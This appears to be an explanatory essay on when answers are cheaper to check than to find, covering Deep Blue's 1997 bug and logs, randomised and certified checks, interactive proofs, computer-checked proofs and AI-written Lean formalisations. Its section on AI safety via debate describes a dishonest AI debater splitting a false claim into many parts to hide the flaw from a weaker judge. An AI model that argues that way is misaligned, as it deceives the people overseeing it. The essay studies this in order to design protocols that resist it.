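The story about the first game comes from the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), for which he interviewed Murray Campbell. Deep Blue was losing near the end of that game and could have held out longer, but its move 44...Rd1 lost at once. Campbell told Foo that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then at the last second played a random move instead, "due to a bug in the program." He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it.

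In the popular version, Kasparov decided that such a strange move must be a sign of "superior intelligence", and he lost game 2 because of this belief. Finley (2012), writing in Wired, attributes the phrase to Campbell, while Boyd, of the University of Houston, attributes it to Silver. But when Campbell spoke to Foo, he called the link to the resignation his theory and said he did not know if it was true.

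Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002) had described the bug ten years earlier. Passages from it appear in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, in a forum discussion with the programmer Robert Hyatt. According to Hsu, the machine's intended move was 44...Rf5. The bug involved how the program managed its time, and it had also made Deep Blue Jr. give away a pawn in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. The team had been trying to track it down for over a month. Joe Hoane, the team's software engineer, fixed it on the night after game 1.

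Campbell and Hsu therefore agree that there was a bug and that the move was random. Retellings have confused other details. *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue's historic win over chess champ Kasparov* describes the random choice as a built-in fall-back rather than a fault. Time places the glitch in game 2 and identifies it as the move that led Kasparov to suspect cheating. Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan on an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead", as if the bug had produced it, but Deep Blue was nowhere near ahead when the bug occurred at move 44 of game 1.

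The accounts conflict most over whether the game 1 move affected Kasparov at all. When Greengard asked him, Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no impact on his later play. Pride could explain that answer, but other evidence supports it. *Deep Thinking* describes him wondering, at the end of game 2, how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could have produced such a masterpiece. That would be an odd description of a machine whose depth had frightened him the day before. He also told reporters in 1997 that Deep Blue had made the mistakes he expected in game 1 and then stopped making them. Greengard dates the shock to game 2, when the machine declined material that Kasparov had offered as bait.

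The bug is well documented, but its effect on the match is mostly guesswork, though not an unreasonable guess. Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, at first dismissed the idea of a random move as nonsense. According to another contributor to the discussion, he had suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move the machine could find, which would have required an enormously deep search. He changed his mind about the bug after going back to Hsu's book, which he had proofread in manuscript. If a specialist could mistake that move for the result of a deep search fifteen years later, Kasparov's assistants could have done the same overnight.

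### A fault or a deep idea?

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault is affecting the machine's choice, and that a move as odd as 44...Rd1 turns up half the time when there is a fault and 1% of the time when there is not. In 10,000 situations, the 100 with a fault would produce 50 odd moves, and the 9,900 without one would produce 99. An odd move would therefore have about a 34% chance (50 in 149) of coming from a fault.

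The remaining 66% of odd moves do not all reflect deeper calculation, because a program that is working as designed can also evaluate a position wrongly. This happened in the same game. Hsu told Spicer that just before the match the team had raised the weights for king safety so far that the scores hit their ceiling, and the machine could no longer distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one. If half of these 99 moves are errors of this sort, only a third of all the odd moves reflect something that the machine found and the observer missed.

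An observer awed by the machine's reputation for brilliance may think that faults are rarer, say 0.1% instead of 1%, which lowers the estimated chance that a fault produced a strange-looking move from 34% to about 5%. The estimate also falls to about 5% if the observer instead expects such a deep player to make strange-looking moves more often, say 10% of the time instead of 1%. With both changes it falls to 0.5%, and hardly anyone would consider a fault, even though nobody has looked inside the machine.

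Neither adjustment is foolish, since strong players do make moves that weaker ones cannot understand. But a program's reputation for strength comes from games in which it worked, so it is poor evidence about whether the program is working now. For one move in game 1, Deep Blue was something like the imaginary RandomBlue, and its choice gave no information about the position, however good its other moves had been.

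Deep Blue's makers could judge far better than Kasparov whether the odd move came from a fault. They had seen the same bug in the game against Christiansen and knew they had not fixed it. If that put the chance of a fault at 10% before the odd move, the move would raise it to 85%. They could also look up which move the program had been about to play.

### The demand for the logs

Kasparov had misread Deep Blue once before, and learning how it chose its move had helped him. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue offered a pawn for no gain he could see. Kasparov's essay in Time, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, describes his amazement, because he believed that a computer could not understand the long-term value of such a sacrifice. He lost the game. He later learned that the move was not a real sacrifice, because the machine had calculated every line up to the point,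 six moves later, where it won the pawn back. This reassured him, and he exploited the usual weaknesses of computers for the rest of the match, which he won.

In 1997 Kasparov again wanted to know how the machine had found its moves. Greengard told Foo it was hard to believe that one machine could play "like God" and then "like an idiot" in the same game. Kasparov suspected that a person had helped with the bishop move, 37.Be4. He asked for the printouts of the machine's calculations, and Weber reports that he was frustrated by IBM's resistance.

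This was a reasonable request for evidence about the process. The moves were public, but nobody could tell from the moves alone whether they came from a deep search, a fault or a hidden grandmaster. *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2* reports that on the day before the final game, IBM agreed to place a copy of the logs with a neutral party. This could have answered the charge of cheating without showing Kasparov, during the match, how Deep Blue scored positions. After the match, Tan promised to publish the logs soon. According to Albert Silver, IBM released them in 2000. The Conversation notes that IBM had taken the machine out of service by then.

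The log that Hyatt reproduces shows that Deep Blue chose 37.Be4, a move Kasparov thought only the world's best players could find, by a margin of a twentieth of a pawn. It at first preferred 37.Qb6, the queen move Kasparov had expected, and scored it at +0.55. When it searched one turn deeper, that score fell to +0.32, and the bishop move scored +0.37. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing before the logs were released, say the machine spent about 15 minutes on the move, but the log records 199 seconds. Kasparov was troubled that the machine could reject 37.Qb6 and yet miss the perpetual check. Schaeffer and Plaat's explanation is that the search was deep enough to show what was wrong with 37.Qb6 but not quite deep enough to show the perpetual check.

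A sceptic need not accept any of this, since IBM produced the logs. In a comment on Albert Silver's article *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015), Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked full-time on the machine, wrote that IBM had been indifferent and had nothing to hide, and asked why it should have to "prove a negative". Another reader replied that IBM could have altered the logs before printing them, and that only a demonstration on the machine would be enough. Even a demonstration might not have settled the question, because Deep Blue did not always choose the same move when given the same position again, and its scores for these two moves were very close.

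Better evidence came from programs unconnected to IBM, because it did not rely on IBM's honesty. If an ordinary engine finds the same move unaided, there is no need to suppose that a grandmaster supplied it. This evidence was not available in May 1997, when leading commercial programs such as Fritz and Hiarcs still went for the pawns. Years later, Hyatt ran Crafty on the position, and in about half a minute it switched from the queen move to the bishop move, as Deep Blue had. Kasparov also ran an engine on the position, using a laptop, for *Deep Thinking*. In less than ten seconds, it slightly preferred 37.Be4 to the queen move. He wrote that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology.

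## When is an answer cheaper to check than to find?

Whether an answer is easier to check than to find depends on the problem, and often on what the producer provides with the answer. Cole's factors were far easier to check than to find, but the draw that Kasparov missed was hard even to confirm.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. A person solving a Sudoku has to try many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Engineers take years to write the code for a site like Instagram, yet any visitor can quickly tell whether it works. The Sudoku is the safer example, because a visitor can see that the site's photos load but not whether it stores passwords securely.

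### A random test for matrix products

A matrix is a table of numbers. The ordinary method for multiplying two matrices, each with n rows and n columns, computes n² entries, and each entry takes n multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications.

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test a claimed matrix product without redoing the multiplication. To test the claim that A times B is C, where all three are n-by-n matrices, the tester tosses a coin n times and writes the results as a column r of 0s and 1s. The tester then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the column this gives with C times r. If C is the true product, the two columns always match.

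Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed product C has 51 in place of the 50. There are four possible columns r:

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
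| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

A wrong product passes the check at most half the time. If C is wrong, at least one entry, say in row i and column j, differs from the true product by some nonzero amount d. The two results then differ in row i by s + d × rⱼ, where s depends on the other coin tosses. This difference cannot be zero both when rⱼ is 0 and when it is 1, so at least one outcome of the jth toss exposes the error, whatever the other tosses are.

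Each trial takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or 3n² multiplications of numbers. For n = 1,000, 20 trials require 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. The probability that a wrong product passes all 20 is at most 1 in 2²⁰, just under one in a million.

That figure holds for every wrong product, regardless of who or what computed it. The software tests Iyengar examined had no such guarantee, because the share of errors they missed depended on which model had made them. Fresh coin tosses also make the trials independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied, which is usually not valid for a series of similar language models.

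The tester must choose r at random after the producer has committed to an answer. A cheat who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. Any fixed check has this weakness. Schoolchildren used to check multiplication by "casting out nines", which compares remainders after division by nine. It accepts 39,326,364, the correct product of 4,729 and 8,316, but it also accepts 39,326,346, because swapping two digits never changes the remainder.

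Freivalds's guarantee also depends on exact arithmetic. If a computer rounds its results, the two columns can differ slightly even when C is right, so the tester has to allow some tolerance, and small errors in C can go undetected.

### Answers that come with certificates

Freivalds's test requires only the answer from the producer. A "yes" or "no" answer may contain too little to test, in which case the producer has to supply more information.

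Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies share a table. A conventional program reports only whether this is possible. A certifying algorithm also outputs a certificate that makes the answer simple to verify. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* uses this example, stated as colouring the points of a network with two colours. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the seating plan. If the answer is no, it is a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, but because their number is odd, the last would have to sit with the first, who is also an enemy. Producing these certificates takes only a small change to the standard program.

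Mehlhorn traces the idea to al-Khwarizmi's work on multiplication and to Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Someone who says that the greatest common divisor of 299 and 221 is 13 can support the claim with the equation 13 = 3 × 299 − 4 × 221. Anyone can easily check that 13 divides both numbers. The equation shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides both 299 and 221 must also divide 13.

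Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher learned the value of certificates from a fault in LEDA, their library of ready-made algorithms. One of its programs tested whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In the early 1990s, the developers received a network that the program had declared non-planar, and a drawing of it without crossings proved the program wrong. A user without such a drawing would have had no reason to doubt the program's answer.

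The repaired test outputs a certificate either way. If the network is planar, the certificate is a drawing. If not, it is one of two patterns, perhaps with extra points along the lines. Kazimierz Kuratowski published a theorem in 1930 showing that every non-planar network contains at least one of them. In one pattern, five points are all joined to each other, and in the other, three points are each joined to the same three other points. An early version of the program found the pattern by removing lines one at a time, leaving a line out whenever the rest was still non-planar. A faulty program can still declare a planar network non-planar, but it cannot produce a valid certificate for that answer, because the network contains neither pattern.

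Mehlhorn says that in 1995 LEDA became the first large software library to adopt certificates as a design principle. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer published a long survey of algorithms that produce certificates in 2011. Mehlhorn adds that a company could keep its program secret and publish only the checker. Users would then have to trust the checker and Kuratowski's theorem, but the checker is much simpler than the planarity test and can be verified with a proof assistant.

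NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A "no" doesn't need a certificate. If the host has three tables instead of two, a seating plan still proves that the guests can be seated, but nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that covers every case in which they can't.

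### Which chess moves can anyone check?

A player who announces mate in two can prove it by giving the first move and a mating answer to each defence. If the opponent has 30 legal replies, there are 30 lines to check. If there are 30 replies at every turn, a mate in five could need 30⁴, or 810,000, lines, and a mate in ten about 20 trillion. Most forced mates need far fewer, because a king in check has few legal replies, but the proof still grows quickly with the number of moves.

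Computers have solved chess positions with few pieces exactly and stored the results in tablebases. The programs work backwards from checkmate. They mark a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. They repeat these two steps until they can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

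The tables are complete for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes a seven-piece position in which the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves. With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece table covering only positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand in each other's way. These make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. The full set is "not on the horizon", and ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* gives its expected size as more than 700 terabytes.

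The partial table covers an ending that Kasparov lost to Anatoly Karpov in the ninth game of their 1984 championship match. Analysts took about thirty years to show convincingly that Kasparov had only one drawing move, 66...Bh1, which anyone can now look up.

Looking it up still means trusting a process. To check the entry, a person would have to check the entries for the positions that can follow, and so on down to the checkmates. The process can also go wrong. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board nearly always becomes a queen, but occasionally a knight, bishop or rook is better. For endings with a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn, Lichess calculates that ignoring these exceptions would cut the number of eight-piece endings to work out from 175 to 8. But it would also leave some entries wrong, and a user couldn't easily tell which.

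Most middlegame moves have neither a table nor a known short certificate. To prove that 37.Be4 was Deep Blue's best move, someone would need to know the result of every alternative against perfect play.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied a version of chess on an n × n board, where each side has one king and the number of other pieces increases with the size of the board. They proved in 1981 that any program that can always tell whether White has a forced win must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

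Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result is also evidence that some wins in generalised chess have no short certificate. Generalised chess is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME, the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in exponential time. If every win had a short certificate that was quick to check, so would every "yes" in EXPTIME, and EXPTIME would equal NP. Hardly any specialist believes this, but it has not been ruled out. They proved that finding the answer is slow, but the lack of short certificates depends on the unproven assumption that NP and EXPTIME differ.

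Little about ordinary chess follows from either conclusion. The theorem describes how the difficulty of chess grows with the size of the board, but the ordinary board is fixed at 8 × 8. It has a fixed number of positions, so a single table could in principle hold all the answers, and in the theory, looking something up in a fixed table counts as easy even if the table would not fit on the planet. The theorem also concerns only the worst case, which the proof reaches by building special positions on huge boards. A short argument could therefore exist for a particular middlegame move on an ordinary board. No theorem rules one out for 37.Be4, though nobody has one.

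### Questioning the producer

A certificate is a fixed piece of evidence. If the checker can instead ask the producer randomly chosen questions, the producer can prove some claims that have no known short certificate.

Suppose a friend claims to be able to tell apart two wines that taste the same to you. No written statement could prove it, but you can toss a coin to choose one of the wines, pour it out of sight and ask your friend which it is. If you repeat this 20 times, someone who can't tell the wines apart has about a one in a million chance of getting every answer right, so 20 correct answers would convince you even though you still can't taste the difference.

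Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A powerful prover that nobody needs to trust answers questions from a much weaker checker. In a small example of how this works for a long calculation, the task is to add up the values of 2xy + x + 3y for all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The total is 10, but the prover claims it is 11.

The checker asks for a formula in x alone, with the two values of y already added together. The correct formula is 4x + 3. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 3 and 7, which add up to 10 and would reveal that the prover's claimed total of 11 is false. So the prover has to send a false formula whose values add up to 11, such as 5x + 3. The checker then picks a random whole number for x between 0 and 999,999, say 17. The prover's formula gives 88, while the true value is 71. The two formulas agree only at x = 0, so the prover had a one in a million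 chance of passing the check.

The prover now has to defend the figure of 88 with another false formula, in y. The checker picks a random y, works out the original formula for that one pair of numbers, and almost certainly finds that the prover's formula gives a different value. This saves no work with two unknowns, but with 100 the sum has about 10³⁰ terms and the checker needs only 100 rounds. As in Freivalds's test, the checker makes the random choice after the prover has committed to an answer.

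Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Interactive proofs cannot verify answers to questions outside PSPACE, so the result is usually written IP = PSPACE. The class includes perfect play in generalised chess if a rule ends every game after a number of moves that grows only as a power of n.

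Interactive proofs reduce the work of checking an answer but not the work of finding it. The honest prover still has to compute the answer, and no machine has computed the true result of most middlegame positions. The question must also have an exact mathematical form, which "Is this a good research paper?" does not.

### Two machines and a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose replacing the checker's random questions with an opponent. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who could not have answered the question decides which system won. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his colleagues say must be tested for each kind of question.

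One example is a debate about how many prime numbers there are below a million. The correct answer is 78,498. Suppose Alice says 78,499. She also has to say how many are below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can therefore reject Alice's total with a few additions and one easy test, instead of checking a million numbers.

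If both debaters play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. Alice writes down every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and its inputs. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of them to locate the step.

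These results assume that a debater can always find the opponent's mistake. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the board game Go. Someone who can't judge a move by a strong program can ask a second copy for the best reply, then ask for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and they can count the score. This can fail when both players miss the same thing. Kasparov and Deep Blue both missed a draw at the end of game 2 in 1997, so a judge who relied on them would have recorded a win for White.

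A dishonest debater can deliberately make an error hard to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Alice, the dishonest debater, splits a false claim into many smaller ones, of which only one is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob may be sure that the argument is wrong but can only guess where. If there are 100 smaller claims, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one.

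Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's smaller claims, and she has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, she can't show that any of his probabilities is unreasonable, so she loses.

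This also defeats some honest arguments. If Alice's conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true and Bob gives each a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being right. The protocol therefore works only for questions with at least one argument that holds up under small changes in these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got this condition wrong in the main theorem of an early version of their paper, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

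The strongest theoretical result so far is in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In its example, Alice claims that most of the correct papers in a field support some assumption, and she lists two thirds of all the papers as supporting it. If her conclusion is false, no more than half of all the papers really do, so at least a quarter of her list is wrong. Bob can check one listed paper at random and have at least a 25% chance of exposing her. But if Alice lists 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's new rules, he can instead point out that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

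If the debate continues through three levels, with each claim resting on 99 further claims, Bob's chance of exposing a lie is at least 1 in 64 per debate. That chance rises to 99% in fewer than 300 debates, even though the bottom level contains 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. However, they assume that the judge is always right about the final small claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions an earlier suggestion that debate may help only judges who are already good enough.

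*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with language models as judges, on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and in the debate condition another model said whether it agreed and why. In one pairing, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the debaters' model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

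The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the formula for imperfect checks, b fell and a hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked less themselves once they had a critic's opinion. They treated the opinion as testimony instead of as a claim to test, so a step meant to help them check the result led them to trust another process. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that debate also did little in some earlier experiments.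 When the judge could see the same text as the debaters, a debate was not significantly better than just asking the judge.

### Is checking generally easier than finding?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent the debate method, thinks checking is much easier than finding in almost every field of research and engineering. He made this claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky. When a reader asked for examples, he mentioned graphics processors and quantum computers. Very few organisations can build either, but people who can run experiments on a finished one can tell whether it is any good.

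John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition comes from problems in NP, whose answers are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because whoever orders a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. One commenter compares it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is too close to six inches to measure easily, you ask for a taller one. Another reader suggests a better example. It is easy to multiply two large primes, but hard for someone who sees only the product to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. As with Cole's problem, the solution is to make the producer hand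 over the factors.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that if he thoroughly researched almost anything he owned, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would find that it was worse than it should be in ways he had not noticed. In the discussion of the post, he describes getting a sore neck from the position of his screen. The pain came hours later, and it took him some effort to find the cause. He could not have checked for this in the shop, because he did not know what to look for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers do not notice, and Wentworth expects the same of AI systems that do research for people.

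These examples show that checking can be hard, but not that it is harder than finding. Wentworth would have had even more trouble building a chair than judging one. One of Christiano's defenders makes this point in the discussion, and says that hidden faults in a refrigerator matter to the dispute only if building a better one would be easier than noticing them. Christiano therefore has the stronger argument about which is easier, at least for most things people buy or commission. But someone deciding whether to rely on a product needs to know whether the check is good enough, which does not follow from its being easier than building the product.

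How good a check has to be depends on what it is for. A commenter on Wentworth's first post observes that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Finding a flaw is even harder when the producer is trying to hide it, because the producer can concentrate on one weak spot while the checker has to examine everything.

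The two sides disagree most clearly about software security. Checking that a large program has no security holes can be harder than writing a secure one. But a claim to have found a hole is usually easy to check, because the finder can demonstrate the attack. Christiano's side concludes that people can have AI systems find flaws in each other's work, as in a debate. A reader of the thread replies that this never establishes that no flaws remain. A working attack is a short proof that a program is insecure, but there is usually no comparable proof that a program is secure.

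Engineers often avoid hard checks by limiting what they will accept. Most websites do not let visitors post HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to make sure it is harmless. Instead, they accept plain text with a few simple formatting marks, which is much easier to check and does almost everything visitors want.

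## What is left to trust when a computer checks a proof?

If a sound program has checked every step of a proof, nobody needs to trust the proof's author. But people still have to trust the program, its axioms and the computer it runs on, and check that the theorem it verified is the one they had in mind. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when a computer did part of a proof that no person could read through.

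### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kempe's flawed proof was of this theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, compiled a list of patterns that groups of neighbouring regions can form. They showed that if any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain a pattern from the list. They also showed that no map containing one of these patterns could be the smallest such map, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would yield a four-colouring of the whole. So no map needs five colours.

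Appel and Haken did the first part largely by hand. The second part, which covered nearly 1,500 patterns in its final form, took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem made mathematics partly empirical. Until then, mathematicians could survey a proof, that is, read it from start to finish and see that it was right. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon's early proofs are brilliant, but his later ones are too long for anyone to follow, and the other Martians begin to justify steps in their own proofs with "Simon says". An appeal to a computer has the same form. We have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but those grounds come from engineering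 and physics.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, accepted that the theorem rests partly on experience but denied that this was new. Anyone who adds up a long column of figures on paper trusts that they copied the digits correctly and paid attention throughout.

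Teller may be right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was also asking how people know they have one. On that question Detlefsen and Luker have the better reply, and the classification of finite simple groups supports them. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. According to Scientific American, the proof of the classification runs to 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. People wrote nearly all of it without computers, but hardly anyone could survey it either. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker study the role of trust and consensus in its history. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one large case had no finished proof until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published one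 of more than 1,000 pages in 2004.

The four-colour proof also had a significant error in the part done by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found it while checking about 40% of that part for a 1981 thesis, and Appel and Haken later repaired it.

Tyler Burge disputed Tymoczko's conclusion more directly in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Someone who follows a long proof relies on memory for the earlier steps, but the reliability of that memory is not one of the proof's premises. Burge thought that accepting another person's result can work in the same way. An intelligible message presented as true is a sign of a rational source, so a reader may accept it unless they have some reason for doubt. Burge extended this to computers, whose output reflects the rationality of the people who made them. If this is right, a person who accepts the four-colour theorem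 from a printout has to see the printout to read it, but needs no evidence about machines to be justified in believing the theorem. Their knowledge of the theorem can still be a priori, meaning that its justification does not come from experience.

The exception for cases where the reader has reason to doubt matters more now than in 1998. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced with AI. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, reports that three of them have since turned out to be wrong because of a sign error. Those three were intelligible and presented as true. A reader who knows about them has a reason to doubt the next paper, and so needs the kind of evidence that Burge hoped to do without.

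### What the kernel does

Software can supply some of that evidence by checking a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

A proof assistant starts from a formal statement, the theorem written in a language with exact rules. The proof can come from anywhere, including a person, a search program or a language model. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows one of its rules.

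A toy kernel for addition needs only two rules. Rule 1 is that any number plus 0 equals itself. Rule 2 is that from a + b = c one may conclude a + (b + 1) = c + 1. This is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4:

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Rule 1 |
| 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Rule 2, from line 1 |
| 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Rule 2, from line 2 |

A proof that 2 + 2 = 5 would first need the line 2 + 1 = 4, and before that 2 + 0 = 3, which neither rule allows. Rule 1 gives only true sums, and rule 2 turns true sums into true sums, so every line the kernel accepts is true, even if its author was guessing or lying. In the formula for imperfect checks, b is therefore zero, and the formula no longer depends on the finder's reliability.

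Real kernels have more rules but work on the same principle. In one design, only the kernel can create a theorem, so the software does not have to keep the proof afterwards. Paulson (2026) traces this design to the computer scientist Robin Milner in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Other systems store the complete proof, which a second kernel can then check.

In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. The proof covered the computer's case analysis as well as the human reasoning, so readers have to trust Coq's small kernel instead of special-purpose programs.

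### From 99% certain to a formal proof

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with help from a student, Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages, plus three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After several years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

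For most purposes 99% certainty is enough, but mathematicians build on each other's theorems, and small doubts about many separate results add up to a large one.

Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. It finished in 2014, after more than ten years. Hales and 21 co-authors described the result in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017). They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking one set of inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours.

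A reader of the Flyspeck proof can skip those calculations but still has to read the statement. It describes a packing as a set of points, the centres of the balls, with every two at least 2 apart. For every packing there must be a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

No software can confirm that the formal statement expresses what Kepler meant, but a person can do it in a few minutes, even though the statement does not look much like a claim about oranges. Each ball has radius 1, so it fills 1/r³ of a sphere of radius r. Dividing the bound on the number of balls by r³ therefore shows that the balls fill at most π/√18, or about 74%, of the sphere, plus c/r, which shrinks to zero as the sphere grows. The HOL Light proof also assumes one result from Isabelle, so a careful reader has to compare the two versions of that result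 as well.

### Three theorems in 2026

Flyspeck took a team of people more than a decade. In 2026, AI systems worked much faster, and the three best-known formal proofs they wrote all use Lean, a proof assistant created by Leonardo de Moura. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that experts review.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups | Riemann hypothesis |
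|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | Over 250,000 lines behind the file with the statement | 17 million lines |
| Definitions a reader must trust | Whole numbers and powers, from Mathlib | About 5,600 lines, written by AI | The zeta function, from Mathlib |
| Proof written for people | Yes, from 1995 | Yes, 10,000 to 15,000 pages | None at release |

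Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of agents running the company's model Claude turned a version of that argument into a formal proof in eleven days. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no mathematics.

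The agents made mistakes up to the last day. That morning, one approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. That evening, other agents caught a similar mistake in a different review. These errors could waste time but could not make the final theorem false, because a sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false lemma.

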